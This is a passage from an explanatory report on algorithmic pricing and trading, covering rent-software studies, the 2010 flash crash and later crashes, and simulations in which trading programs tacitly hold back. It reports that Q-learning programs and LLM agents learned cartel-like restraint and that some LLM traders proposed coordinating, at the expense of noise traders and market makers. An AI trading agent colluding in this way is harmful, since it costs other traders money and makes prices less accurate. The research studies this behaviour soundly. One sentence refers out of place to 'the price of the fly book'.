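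Larger estimates of the cost to renters rest on stronger assumptions. Calder-Wang and Kim's slides for a February 2026 conference give a headline figure of $53 a month. In their paper, that is the hypothetical effect if all of RealPage's customers, including those on LRO, had coordinated fully. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to a summary by the National Low Income Housing Coalition. The Council's report, *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), covers only the cost of coordination and leaves out any benefit from rents that follow demand more closely.

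The Council's figure isn't independent confirmation either, because its technical appendix takes its demand estimates from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's own paper. In that version, a typical building lost 4.8% of its tenants when it raised rent by 1%. Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised that loss to 3.3%. Their national total also needs correcting, from $1.5 billion a year to about $1.26 billion ($25 a month on 4.2 million apartments).

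### What the rent studies cannot settle

The better fit for joint profit could arise even if nobody set out to maximise it. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software, but they list several ways it could have arrived at such rents. The vendor might have programmed it to maximise joint profit. The software might also have underestimated how many tenants would leave after an increase, a mistake that sellers can make when their prices happen to rise and fall together. They say that their results cannot establish whether anyone broke the law.

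The test also compares only two theories, so a third could fit better than both. One possibility is that shared information affects rents. RealPage's software draws on rent data from many landlords, and knowing more about demand can change the rent a landlord would choose even if it cared only about its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper, describes a method, still in development, for identifying rents too high for any amount of shared information to explain unless landlords also punish those who undercut.

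More frequent data would also help, because researchers can't tell from one observation a year whether a landlord responds within days when a neighbour cuts its rent.

### The spread of AI pricing

Studies of single markets don't show how common such software is across the economy. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, looked for evidence of it in American job advertisements. They counted an advertisement as an AI pricing job if it asked for AI skills and contained the word "pricing". Their share of all pricing jobs grew more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, but from a tiny base, and it peaked at 1.5% in 2021.

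Job advertisements are an indirect measure. They miss an Amazon seller or a landlord who subscribes to a vendor's tool without hiring anyone. They may also count firms that build pricing tools for others. Deloitte, a consulting firm, posted the most AI pricing jobs, according to a Kansas City Fed bulletin that shares two authors with the paper.

Firms that hired for AI pricing also raised their markups faster. In the bulletin, an increase of one percentage point in the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs is associated with 0.3% more cumulative growth in markups and over 1% more growth in sales. But the adopters were already larger and more productive, so AI pricing need not have caused the difference. Adams and colleagues also reproduce the higher markups in a model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn what its customers will pay. A monopolist has no rivals to coordinate with, so rising markups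 among adopters are not by themselves evidence that competition has weakened.

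## How did automated trading produce flash crashes?

A flash crash is a very large price fall that largely reverses within minutes or hours. It is obvious at once and exchanges record every trade, whereas price rises caused by rental or petrol software build up over months and researchers have to estimate them. Even so, experts can disagree for years about what caused a flash crash.

The causes of the flash crash of 6 May 2010 are still disputed. That afternoon, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets.

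### A large sale in a nervous market

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index. A fund that owns shares can hedge by selling E-minis, because it then gains on the contracts if its shares lose value.

Worries about European government debt had unsettled the market all day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund group, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the group had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours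 to sell.

The CFTC and SEC staff describe the following sequence:

1. Many of the first contracts went to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long. They built up a position of about 3,300 contracts.
2. Between 2:41 and 2:44, these traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their risk, and so competed with the fund for the same buyers. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.
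3. All this trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.
4. Arbitrageurs, who profit when two prices for nearly the same thing diverge, bought the cheap E-minis. At the same time they sold individual shares or SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500. SPY therefore fell about 3% too.
5. With too few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders bought from and sold to one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

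### Why a volume target makes a seller speed up

Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and a program sells 9% of the previous minute's total volume. In its first minute it sells 900. If the buyers keep those contracts, the total volume is 10,900, so the program sells 981 in the next minute, and its sales soon level off at 989 a minute.

If fast traders resell each of the program's contracts four times within the minute, its 900 sales lead to 4,500 trades. Total volume is then 14,500, so the program sells 1,305 contracts in the next minute. The table shows how its sales change over time for different numbers of resales.

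| Resales of each contract | Sold in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
| 4 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,606 | 1,636 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,953 | 3,185 | 6,313 | keeps growing |

If each contract sold is then resold *k* times, it adds 1 + *k* trades to this minute's volume, and therefore 0.09 × (1 + *k*) contracts to the next minute's sales. Sales level off if that product is below 1, but with 11 or more resales it is above 1 and sales keep growing, as the price of the fly book did.

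A volume target is meant to keep an order small relative to the market, but it assumes that heavy trading means many willing buyers. The resale numbers, though invented, show how that assumption can fail. Volume is higher in the last row than in the first only because the same contracts change hands more often, and nobody wants to hold more of them.

The volume loop cannot explain the whole crash, though. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, when prices were rising rapidly. It was therefore selling about two and a half times as fast during the recovery as during the fall, but by then other people were willing to buy.

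### Buyers withdraw and return

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

The worst disruption in individual shares came later. Many market makers had programs that stopped when prices moved beyond a set limit, so that staff could assess whether the prices were data errors, whether exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms then offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely.

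Each of these pauses made sense for the firm that used it, but many firms reached their limits at the same time. Sell orders kept arriving, including stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. Some of these orders could be matched only with stub quotes, offers at absurd prices that market makers had posted because a rule required them to always quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

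More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

### Sixteen fast traders behaving normally

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on who did what. They used confidential CME records identifying the account on each side of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold throughout the day but ended up holding little. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200, as market makers.

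Neither the high-frequency traders nor the market makers could have absorbed the fund's sale. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Both groups bought as the price began to fall, but the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts just before the pause, while the market makers kept theirs until after it.

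Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the high-frequency traders had changed their behaviour during the fall. They measured how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second, on the three earlier days, and compared that relationship with the one during the fall. The relationship changed for the market makers, but they found no significant change for the high-frequency traders.

These traders normally acted slightly ahead of everyone else. On the earlier days, they made 34% of all sales to standing bids at the best available price. Their share was 55% for the last 100 contracts sold before that price fell, and only 15% for the first 100 at the new, lower price. They tended to take the last good offers to trade before the price moved, and the pattern was similar on 6 May. This costs slower traders a fraction of a cent on the dollar on an ordinary day, but it may do more damage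 when hardly any offers are left.

It is harder to say how much damage high-frequency traders did. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in a 2014 version of their paper that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published version draws no causal conclusion from the link between the traders' holdings and prices, because each affects the other. The stronger reading remains common. For example, Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, cites the published paper for the view that these traders amplified the crash without triggering it.

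These programs seem to have done what their owners intended. The crash therefore differed from the 2012 software fault at the trading firm Knight Capital, which testing one firm's program could have revealed.

### Was one seller big enough?

One objection to the official account is that the fund's sale was too small to have triggered the crash, since its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day.

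But total volume is a poor measure, since so much of it was the same contracts passing back and forth. A better comparison is with traders who were building up or reducing positions for longer than a few minutes. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold over 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought only about 50,000. The fund accounted for about 35,000 of the sales, more than the whole gap of 30,000. Its sale was therefore large compared with the demand available at the time, although this doesn't prove that it caused the crash, because other traders might have behaved differently without the fund.

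Eric Hunsader of the market data firm Nanex raises a different objection in Euromoney's *Securities trading*. He calls the fund's program a red herring and blames a single trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, using up ten levels of standing bids. If he is right, that burst of selling did more immediate harm than the fund's steadier sales. But the trader had those contracts because the fund had sold them, so Hunsader's account is partly compatible with the official one. Nanex also argued that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, who obtained the fund's own trading data, found that half of its orders were market orders, which do execute immediately.

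Other researchers emphasize fragmentation, the trading of the same security, or two near-equivalents, in many separate places. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash. If arbitrageurs stop trading, a willing buyer of SPY in New York doesn't help someone selling E-minis in Chicago. Madhavan found that the exchange-traded funds whose prices fell to stub-quote levels were those whose trading was relatively scattered across venues. Fragmentation may explain why some securities fell so far, but the market was just as fragmented on days without a crash, so a crash also needs a trigger.

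Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined every change to the visible order book, timed to the millisecond. They consider the official explanation consistent with the data, and their simulated market can produce a crash from a large sale under similar conditions. They also found that reports of SPY trades began to arrive late about when the crash started, so traders saw increasingly old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately after.

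The relabelling came shortly after the five-second pause, so it is a second possible reason for the recovery. Traders may have returned because the pause gave them time to place orders, because they could trust the data again, or for both reasons. The delays could also have been only a symptom of heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

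In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis on his own from London, with manipulating the market by spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand.

The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction* (2016) explains how Sarao's program worked. The program placed four to six very large sell orders at successive prices, starting at least three or four price steps above the best offer. Whenever the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, usually within half a second, so that they stayed visible but almost never sold. Traders who saw so much apparent supply might sell because they expected prices to fall, and Sarao could then buy cheaply. Of the 19,888 orders the program placed this way over several years, only 90 sold in full or in part. Sarao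 made at least $9.7 million from the program.

According to the CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16*, the program ran for more than four hours on the day of the crash. Its orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016) reported that Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. To settle the civil case, he also admitted all of the CFTC's allegations, including that he contributed to the crash.

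His guilt is therefore settled, but it is still unclear what part he played in the crash. He could know that his orders were fake without knowing how they affected a market with thousands of other participants. The timing also counts against the claim, since the program's orders were gone by 2:40, a minute before the steep fall began. According to the court's figures, the price fell by an average of just over one step of 0.25 index points while the program was running. The E-mini fell by more than 200 such steps in the crash.

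Aldrich and colleagues tested the claim more directly. They confirmed that sell orders far from the current price had piled up in the hour before the crash, as one would expect from Sarao's program. But they found that such imbalances normally have little or no effect on later prices, and concluded that he was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They could not exclude the possibility that some programs stopped buying because of those distant orders, since nobody outside the firms knows how their programs worked.

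### Three later episodes

Similar events have since occurred in other markets. In two of them, official investigators looked for a single cause and did not find one.

| Date and market | What happened | Immediate trigger | Selling or buying that took little account of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010, US share index futures | fell over 5% in under five minutes, then recovered | large sale, according to the official report | the fund's volume-based program |
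| 15 October 2014, US Treasury bonds | the 10-year yield fell 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within 12 minutes | none identified | none identified |
| 7 October 2016, sterling | fell about 9% against the dollar and soon regained much of it | none identified | stop-loss orders and hedging of options |
| 10 October 2025, cryptocurrencies | exchanges closed over $19 billion of positions in 24 hours | US tariff announcement | automatic closing of losing positions |

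The 2014 event was a flash rally, because a bond's price rises when its yield falls. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour before, but nothing in the news explained the sudden move and reversal. Liquidity had already thinned. During the move, banks that deal in Treasuries offered much worse prices, while automated trading firms kept quoting but in smaller amounts. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*, a joint staff report that US agencies published the following year, found no equivalent of the 2010 fund. This case is therefore the best evidence that prices in a thin automated market can move sharply and reverse without one huge order, although the investigation may have missed a trigger.

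Sterling fell just after midnight in London, when few people trade it. A 2017 report by a committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements pointed to a combination of causes. Banks that had sold options on the currency had to sell more sterling as it fell, to keep their risk in balance, and stop-loss orders added to the selling. A pause in futures trading at the CME may have made matters worse, because some programs used the futures price as a guide for trading the currency itself. When they lost that guide, their owners' offers disappeared. In 2010 a pause in the same exchange's E-mini market came just before the recovery, but the sterling case shows that halting one market can also remove information that another depends on.

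### How forced sales spread in October 2025

The crypto episode had the clearest feedback loop and outside shock. Much crypto trading is in perpetual futures. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that these contracts follow the price of a coin, never expire and require only a deposit instead of the full price. In an example from *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a price fall of about 10% wipes out a trader's $1,000 deposit, which implies a position of around $10,000. To avoid being left with the loss, the exchange automatically closes, or "liquidates", the position before or at about that point.

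Closing a bet on rising prices means selling. Suppose bad news takes a coin from $100 to $95. Traders whose positions were 20 times their deposits have lost their entire deposits, and the exchange sells their positions. If those sales push the price to $90, the same happens to traders at 10 times their deposits, and at $80 it happens to those at five times. These sales happen whether or not the owners have changed their minds about the coin. Like the 2010 fund's program, liquidation follows a rule that does not wait for a better price, but it reacts to price rather than volume.

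On 10 October 2025, the US government unexpectedly announced heavy tariffs on Chinese imports. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) names the announcement as the trigger for the crash and reports that liquidity evaporated as Bitcoin dropped to 18% below its record high. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the liquidation cascade to 20:50 UTC.

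As a last resort, some exchanges then used auto-deleveraging. When an exchange cannot close losing positions in the market without a shortfall, it forcibly closes the positions of traders on the winning side. According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), the exchange Hyperliquid closed $2.05 billion of positions this way that day, between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC. The first wave hit mostly smaller coins, and a later one hit Bitcoin, Ether and other large coins. Auto-deleveraging protects the exchange but can lead to more selling, because a trader who had bet against a coin to protect a holding elsewhere loses that protection without warning and may sell the holding.

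It is uncertain how much of the fall came from these forced sales and how much from the tariff news. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* characterises the process as "subcritical", meaning that each liquidation triggered fewer than one further liquidation on average. Such a chain dies out by itself but can still do a lot of damage. If every $1 of forced sales led to another $0.80, an initial $1 billion would grow to a total of $5 billion. On this reading, liquidations amplified an external shock but could not have sustained the fall alone.

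Prices alone don't establish what caused a cascade. The same paper classifies seven crypto cascades by whether prices showed signs of instability beforehand. Prices showed no such signs before the October 2025 cascade, which suggests an outside shock. But the April 2025 cascade also followed tariff news, and prices did show signs of instability before it. The paper also states that its labels do not identify causes.

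The best data are also incomplete. Hyperliquid's record of individual trades, on which the paper relies, begins only in May 2025, so it covers only the October cascade out of the seven. Binance, another large exchange, no longer publishes its record of individual liquidations. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), which studies the same seven events on Binance, therefore infers forced sales within the day from changes in the number of open contracts and in the balance of buying and selling. It also describes October 2025 as a "collateral-depeg" cascade, in which assets that traders had deposited as security fell below their expected value. That would have triggered liquidations even for some traders whose bets had barely changed in value. It is a third possible cause of the crash, alongside the tariff news and the forced sales.

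## Can trading programs learn to hold back against one another?

Trading programs can do harm by trading too little, as well as by trading too much at once, as many do in a flash crash. Suppose a few funds know that a stock is underpriced. The more they buy, the faster its price rises and the less they earn on each share. If they all buy less than they would in competition, they earn more in total, much as sellers in a cartel do by keeping prices high. In several simulations, programs have learned to hold back in this way.

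### Trading on private information

Most of these simulations build on a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Each period, informed traders learn what an asset will be worth at the end of the period, and they place orders. Noise traders place orders for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. The market maker sees only the total, so it cannot tell which orders come from people who know something. It sets

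price = expected value + λ × total order

where λ is the price impact of one unit. Everyone trades at that price.

Tran and Yu use a version with two informed traders. The asset's value typically differs from expectations by 1, which can stand for $1, and the noise traders' total order is typically 1 unit in either direction (both are standard deviations). In the Nash equilibrium, λ is 0.471, and each informed trader orders 0.71 units for every dollar of difference between the asset's value and expectations. The table shows the average outcome when an asset that others expect to be worth $10 is really worth $11.

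| Own order and rival's order | Average price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 and 0.71 (Nash) | $10.67 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 0.53 and 0.53 (cartel) | $10.50 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| 0.80 and 0.53 (deviating from the cartel) | $10.63 | 0.298 | 0.199 |

With price impact held at its Nash value, each cartel member earns 9/8 of its Nash profit. This 12.5% gain is small compared with the gain in the pricing market of Calvano and colleagues, where monopoly prices raise profits by about half. As in that market, deviating raises a trader's profit for one period. If the rival responds by trading at the Nash level for ever, holding back is worth more than deviating when the discount factor exceeds 0.53.

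But the rival must first notice the deviation, which is harder than noticing a price cut. Deviating adds only 0.27 units to the total order in this example, while the noise traders typically add or subtract a whole unit. When Tran and Yu instructed language models to punish suspiciously large total orders, the noise alone often triggered the punishment.

### Who pays when informed traders hold back

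The cartel's extra profit comes from the market maker if price impact stays fixed, and from the noise traders if the market maker adjusts it.

| | Price impact | Informed traders' joint profit | Noise traders' loss | Market maker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0 |
| Cartel, price impact fixed | 0.471 | 0.530 | 0.471 | 0.059 |
| Cartel, price impact adjusts | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

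A market maker that keeps losing money will eventually change its prices. When informed orders are smaller, the market maker learns less from a large total order because more of it is noise. But each unit of informed trading also reflects a larger difference in value, and this second effect is stronger here. Price impact rises to 0.500, so people who trade for ordinary reasons pay more. The cartel's gain shrinks from 12.5% to about 6%.

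Prices become less accurate in both cases. When an asset is worth $1 more than expected, its price rises by an average of 67 cents in the Nash equilibrium but 50 cents with a cartel. The cartel therefore gives a worse estimate to anyone who uses the price to judge the asset's value.

### Restraint through punishment

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs. A new asset trades each period, and each program knows the new asset's value and the previous asset's value and price. Dou, Goldstein and Ji also added contrarian investors, who ignore news about the asset, buy when its price is below its usual level and sell when it is above. These investors represent pension funds that hedge, or individuals who expect price movements to reverse.

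In a market with many contrarian investors and very little noise, the programs' average profit index was about 0.75. Even a full cartel gains little, so their profits were only about 10% above the Nash level.

The index by itself is weak evidence of learned cooperation. The programs could choose from only 15 order sizes, ranging from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the Nash order, and two programs choosing among these at random would have had an index of nearly 0.7. Better evidence comes from a test in which Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the programs' memory. That price was the only sign of how aggressively a rival had traded, and without it the index dropped to zero.

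Dou and colleagues also forced one trained program to trade harder for a single period. Both programs traded harder in the next period and lost money in it. In another test, they added a surprise noise order without intervening in either program. An order worth 0.25% of a program's usual order had no effect on average. Surprise orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to a similar burst of aggressive trading, which was much weaker a period later. A price trigger would produce this pattern, because the programs would hold back until the price moved further than the asset's value justified, then trade hard for a while. It also means that the programs punish one another even when neither has deviated.

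Trading programs can learn to hold back without working out what their rivals did. Early in training, large orders look profitable because the rival is ordering at random. As the programs explore less, both place large orders, and their estimates of what these orders earn fall. Through occasional experiments, they then find that smaller orders earn more after a moderate price movement. Both programs start to order less after such movements, which makes the next price movement moderate too. After a large price movement, they still estimate that large orders earn more.

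### Restraint through bad luck

With more noise, the programs stopped responding to one another but still held back. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a learning bias. To illustrate it with the two-trader example, suppose the asset is worth $11, the rival orders 0.53, and price impact is fixed.

| Noise traders' order | Profit from ordering 0.80 | Profit from ordering 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 1 unit | −0.08 | 0.02 |
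| Sell 1 unit | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The larger order earns more on average, but noise makes its profit vary more, so a program is more likely to drop it by mistake than the smaller one. After several periods in which noise traders happen to buy, the program may rate the larger order below the smaller one and rarely test it again, just as a pricing program can abandon a good price too early. Good luck has a less lasting effect, because the program keeps choosing the order it has overrated and so corrects its estimate.

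Both programs profit from this mistake, as long as both make it. Dou and colleagues call it collusion through "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger. They found the following pattern:

| | Little noise | Much noise |
|---|---|---|
| Many contrarian investors | punishment | learning bias |
| Few contrarian investors | learning bias | learning bias |

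Contrarian investors absorb large orders from informed traders. When contrarians are scarce, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the total order. Informed traders must then keep their orders small relative to the noise to protect their advantage, so the price reveals too little about who traded aggressively.

More noise weakens restraint that depends on punishment but strengthens restraint that comes from bad luck. Patience affects only the first kind, while adding informed traders reduces both.

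Restraint made the market less liquid and prices less accurate whichever way it arose, but different traders bore the losses. With many contrarian investors and little noise, each program earned about 54 a period, and the contrarian investors lost about 108. They would have lost about 98 at the Nash equilibrium, so most of their loss is the ordinary cost of trading against someone better informed. With few contrarian investors, noise traders bore nearly all the losses.

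### A forced deviation that nobody answers

Tran and Yu's audit, which compares copies of a market with and without a forced deviation, supports the bad-luck explanation. Their trading market has no contrarian investors, so punishment should not arise. Two Q-learners closed 86% of the gap between the Nash and cartel order sizes, although their profit index was only 0.46. When Tran and Yu forced one learner to place its most profitable order, the other did not react, and the deviation earned an extra 23% of a period's Nash profit. In a version with a tenth of the noise, the rival did respond, but the deviation was still profitable.

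The threat of punishment cannot explain the restraint, because programs that gave no weight to future profits held back even more, ordering less than a cartel would. The restraint disappeared when each program also updated its estimates for orders it had not placed. The same kind of program did punish price cuts in Tran and Yu's pricing market, so results from one market may not carry over to the other.

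A firm whose trading program holds back because of bad luck has as much reason to fix it as a seller does to fix a pricing error. Dou and colleagues warn that a firm needs the right model of the market to calculate what larger orders would have earned, but it could learn from even a rough model that its program should trade more. This kind of restraint therefore looks fragile among sophisticated competitors.

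Another problem is that the sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second during normal US share-trading hours, that would take from three to more than 8,000 years. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds already train such programs in simulated markets. Punishment learned in a simulator might not work against an unfamiliar rival, since trained pricing programs lost most of their extra profit when researchers paired them with different rivals. A program that has wrongly stopped placing large orders, however, would presumably carry that habit into any market. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) points out that most work of this kind in economics and finance uses Q-learning with a table, so faster methods may give different results.

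Some critics object to the word "collusion", though other traders lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called. Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, but acknowledge that the learning bias might not count under Calvano and colleagues' stricter definition.

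### Language models as traders

Tran and Yu also had LLM agents trade in the Kyle market. None punished a deviation unless its instructions told it to, and the agents earned no more than the Nash profit. Some still appeared to collude because they hardly adjusted their orders to the amount of noise. In theory, informed traders should double their orders when noise doubles, since it hides twice as much. Two agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, barely changed theirs:

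| Typical noise order | Nash order | Cartel order | Agents' order | Position between Nash (0) and cartel (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.80 | −5.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.91 | −1.16 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.37 |

These agents competed fiercely in the first market but held back more than a cartel would in the last, so testing only one of the two would mislead a researcher. GPT-5.5, which reasoned before answering, stayed close to the Nash order whether noise was low or high.

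Training also produced behaviour that only looked like collusion. A smaller Qwen model trained against copies of itself learned to order exactly the number that its prompt gave as the asset's value. In the market with the most noise, this happened to earn about as much as a cartel would, but the model ordered the same amount when it had no rival. When Qwen3-8B traders could send one message per period, 79% to 84% of their messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no trader responded to deviations.

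### Market makers that quote too wide

The market maker in these experiments follows a pricing formula, but real market makers also use algorithms and compete with one another. *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) studies Q-learning programs acting as market makers.

A market maker must guard against adverse selection, the risk that the people who accept its offers know more than it does. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $9 or $11, and a fifth of customers know which. These informed customers buy only when it is worth $11, while the rest buy or sell at random. An asset that someone has just bought is worth $10.20 on average, so a market maker has to charge at least $10.20 to avoid a loss. Competition should push the price down to about that level.

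The programs learned to allow for adverse selection, but they charged more than the competitive price. Their markup was larger when the profits they observed were a less reliable guide to a price's average profit. It was also larger when there was no adverse selection, which is when market makers should be able to offer the best prices. More market makers reduced the markup.

Colliard writes in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive* that noisy results make it hard for market-making programs to learn whether a lower price would be profitable, and they stop exploring too soon. This resembles the learning bias in informed traders. Punishment is an unlikely cause because these market makers, as Dou and colleagues describe them, have no memory of past conditions to react to.

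Colliard and colleagues also report that the gap between the programs' buying and selling prices responds more to increases in adverse selection than to decreases. Investigators could look for this pattern in real quotes.

### Programs that plan ahead

A later Wharton School project, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), concerns programs that trade too aggressively together. Its model includes trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Suppose informed speculators buy together and push a $10 asset to $10.50. Trend followers then buy, pushing it to $11.50, and the speculators sell to them before the price falls back. The same plan works in reverse, starting with a coordinated sale. Other traders could profit by betting against the bubble, but in the model they have limited means to do so.

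Such a plan is hard to sustain. Once the asset reaches $11.50, each speculator wants to sell before the others. If one spoils the plan early and no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it. In simulations, programs that combined reinforcement learning with explicit planning still found such strategies without communicating. They used a sequence of price triggers, and settled on destabilising strategies when trend following was strong.

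In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) describes the result as bubbles, crash-like reversals and more volatile prices. Prices overshoot the asset's value, whereas when programs hold back, prices move too little towards it. The strategy depends on enough investors following trends, and the simulations do not show how often this happens in real markets.

### Is there evidence from real markets?

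None of these studies shows the effect in a real market. Goldstein says that data limitations make empirical work difficult and presents simulation as the alternative. Restraint is especially hard to detect from outside, because a fund that buys 0.53 units instead of 0.71 places the same orders whether it is holding back or is less sure of the asset's value.

The technology is already in use, however. Dou and colleagues report that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, and that leading hedge funds are adopting AI for trading. They also cite market research by Chen, Peng and Zhou, which found that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from individual investors who trade on price patterns. Such investors also lose in some of the simulations, but a single well-informed program could earn those profits even if its rivals did not hold back. Christie and Schultz's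 1994 work found evidence of collusion in a real financial market, but among human dealers on Nasdaq.

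## Do AI traders sell at the same time under stress?

Trading programs that hold back cost other traders a little money every day. A rarer and more severe problem occurs when many programs sell at once, even though each sells only as a precaution.

Suppose 400 programs hold 300 shares each, and each has a 10% chance of selling everything on a bad day. If they decide independently, about 40 of them sell, and hardly ever more than 60. If they all depend on the same trigger, they all sell on about one bad day in ten, for a total of 120,000 shares, and none sells on the others. Average sales are 12,000 shares per bad day in both cases, but with a shared trigger the market occasionally has to absorb ten times that amount.

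Trading programs can sell at the same time because they read the same news, run on the same model or apply similar risk limits, such as a rule to sell after a 3% loss. Similar risk limits can also set off a chain of forced sales, as in the crypto liquidations of October 2025.

### August 2007

Quantitative funds, which choose shares with statistical models, ran into this problem long before LLMs existed. In the week of 6 August 2007, several very successful ones suffered unprecedented losses within three days, although the S&P 500 ended the week higher. These funds bought shares that their models rated as cheap and sold short those rated as expensive. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which pays off if the price falls. Combining the two should protect a fund from movements in the whole market. But many funds used similar data and methods, so they held similar portfolios. When one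 fund closes such a portfolio, it sells the "cheap" shares and buys back the "expensive" ones, and every similar fund loses on both.

The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple version of the strategy on real share prices. Without borrowing, it lost nearly 7% from Tuesday to Thursday and regained about 6% on Friday. They suggested that a large fund or a bank's trading desk had closed its portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. This remains a hypothesis because they could not see the funds' trades. The quick rebound supports it, since losses caused by lasting bad news about the companies would not have reversed by Friday.

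The losses could spread through borrowing. Suppose a fund with $100 million of its own money holds $400 million of shares and has sold short another $400 million, so its positions total eight times its capital. Another fund's trades push the shares it holds down 2% and the shares it has shorted up 2%, which costs it $16 million. If its positions can't exceed eight times its remaining $84 million, or $672 million, it must close $128 million of them. Those trades move prices further against similar funds, which then have to close positions too.

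Each fund has good reason to cut its positions, because further losses could bankrupt it. When all the funds do this at once, their own trades increase the losses they lock in. A fund that could have waited until Friday would have recovered most of its money.

Similar conditions exist today, whether or not AI makes the trading decisions. In July 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing and correlated bets on recent price trends could deepen a fall in share prices, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

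### A run on a fund

Learning programs can also rush to sell when nothing is wrong. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe experiments from their 2025 working paper for the European Central Bank. Each AI agent owns shares in a mutual fund and either redeems them, which means returning them to the fund for cash, or stays invested. Redeeming brings a small but certain return, while an investor who stays gets nothing if the fund defaults. The best choice depends on economic fundamentals, meaning the underlying conditions that determine how much the fund can repay:

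- When fundamentals are weak, the fund fails whatever the investors do, so they should redeem.
- When fundamentals are strong, the fund could survive even if everyone redeemed, so they should stay.
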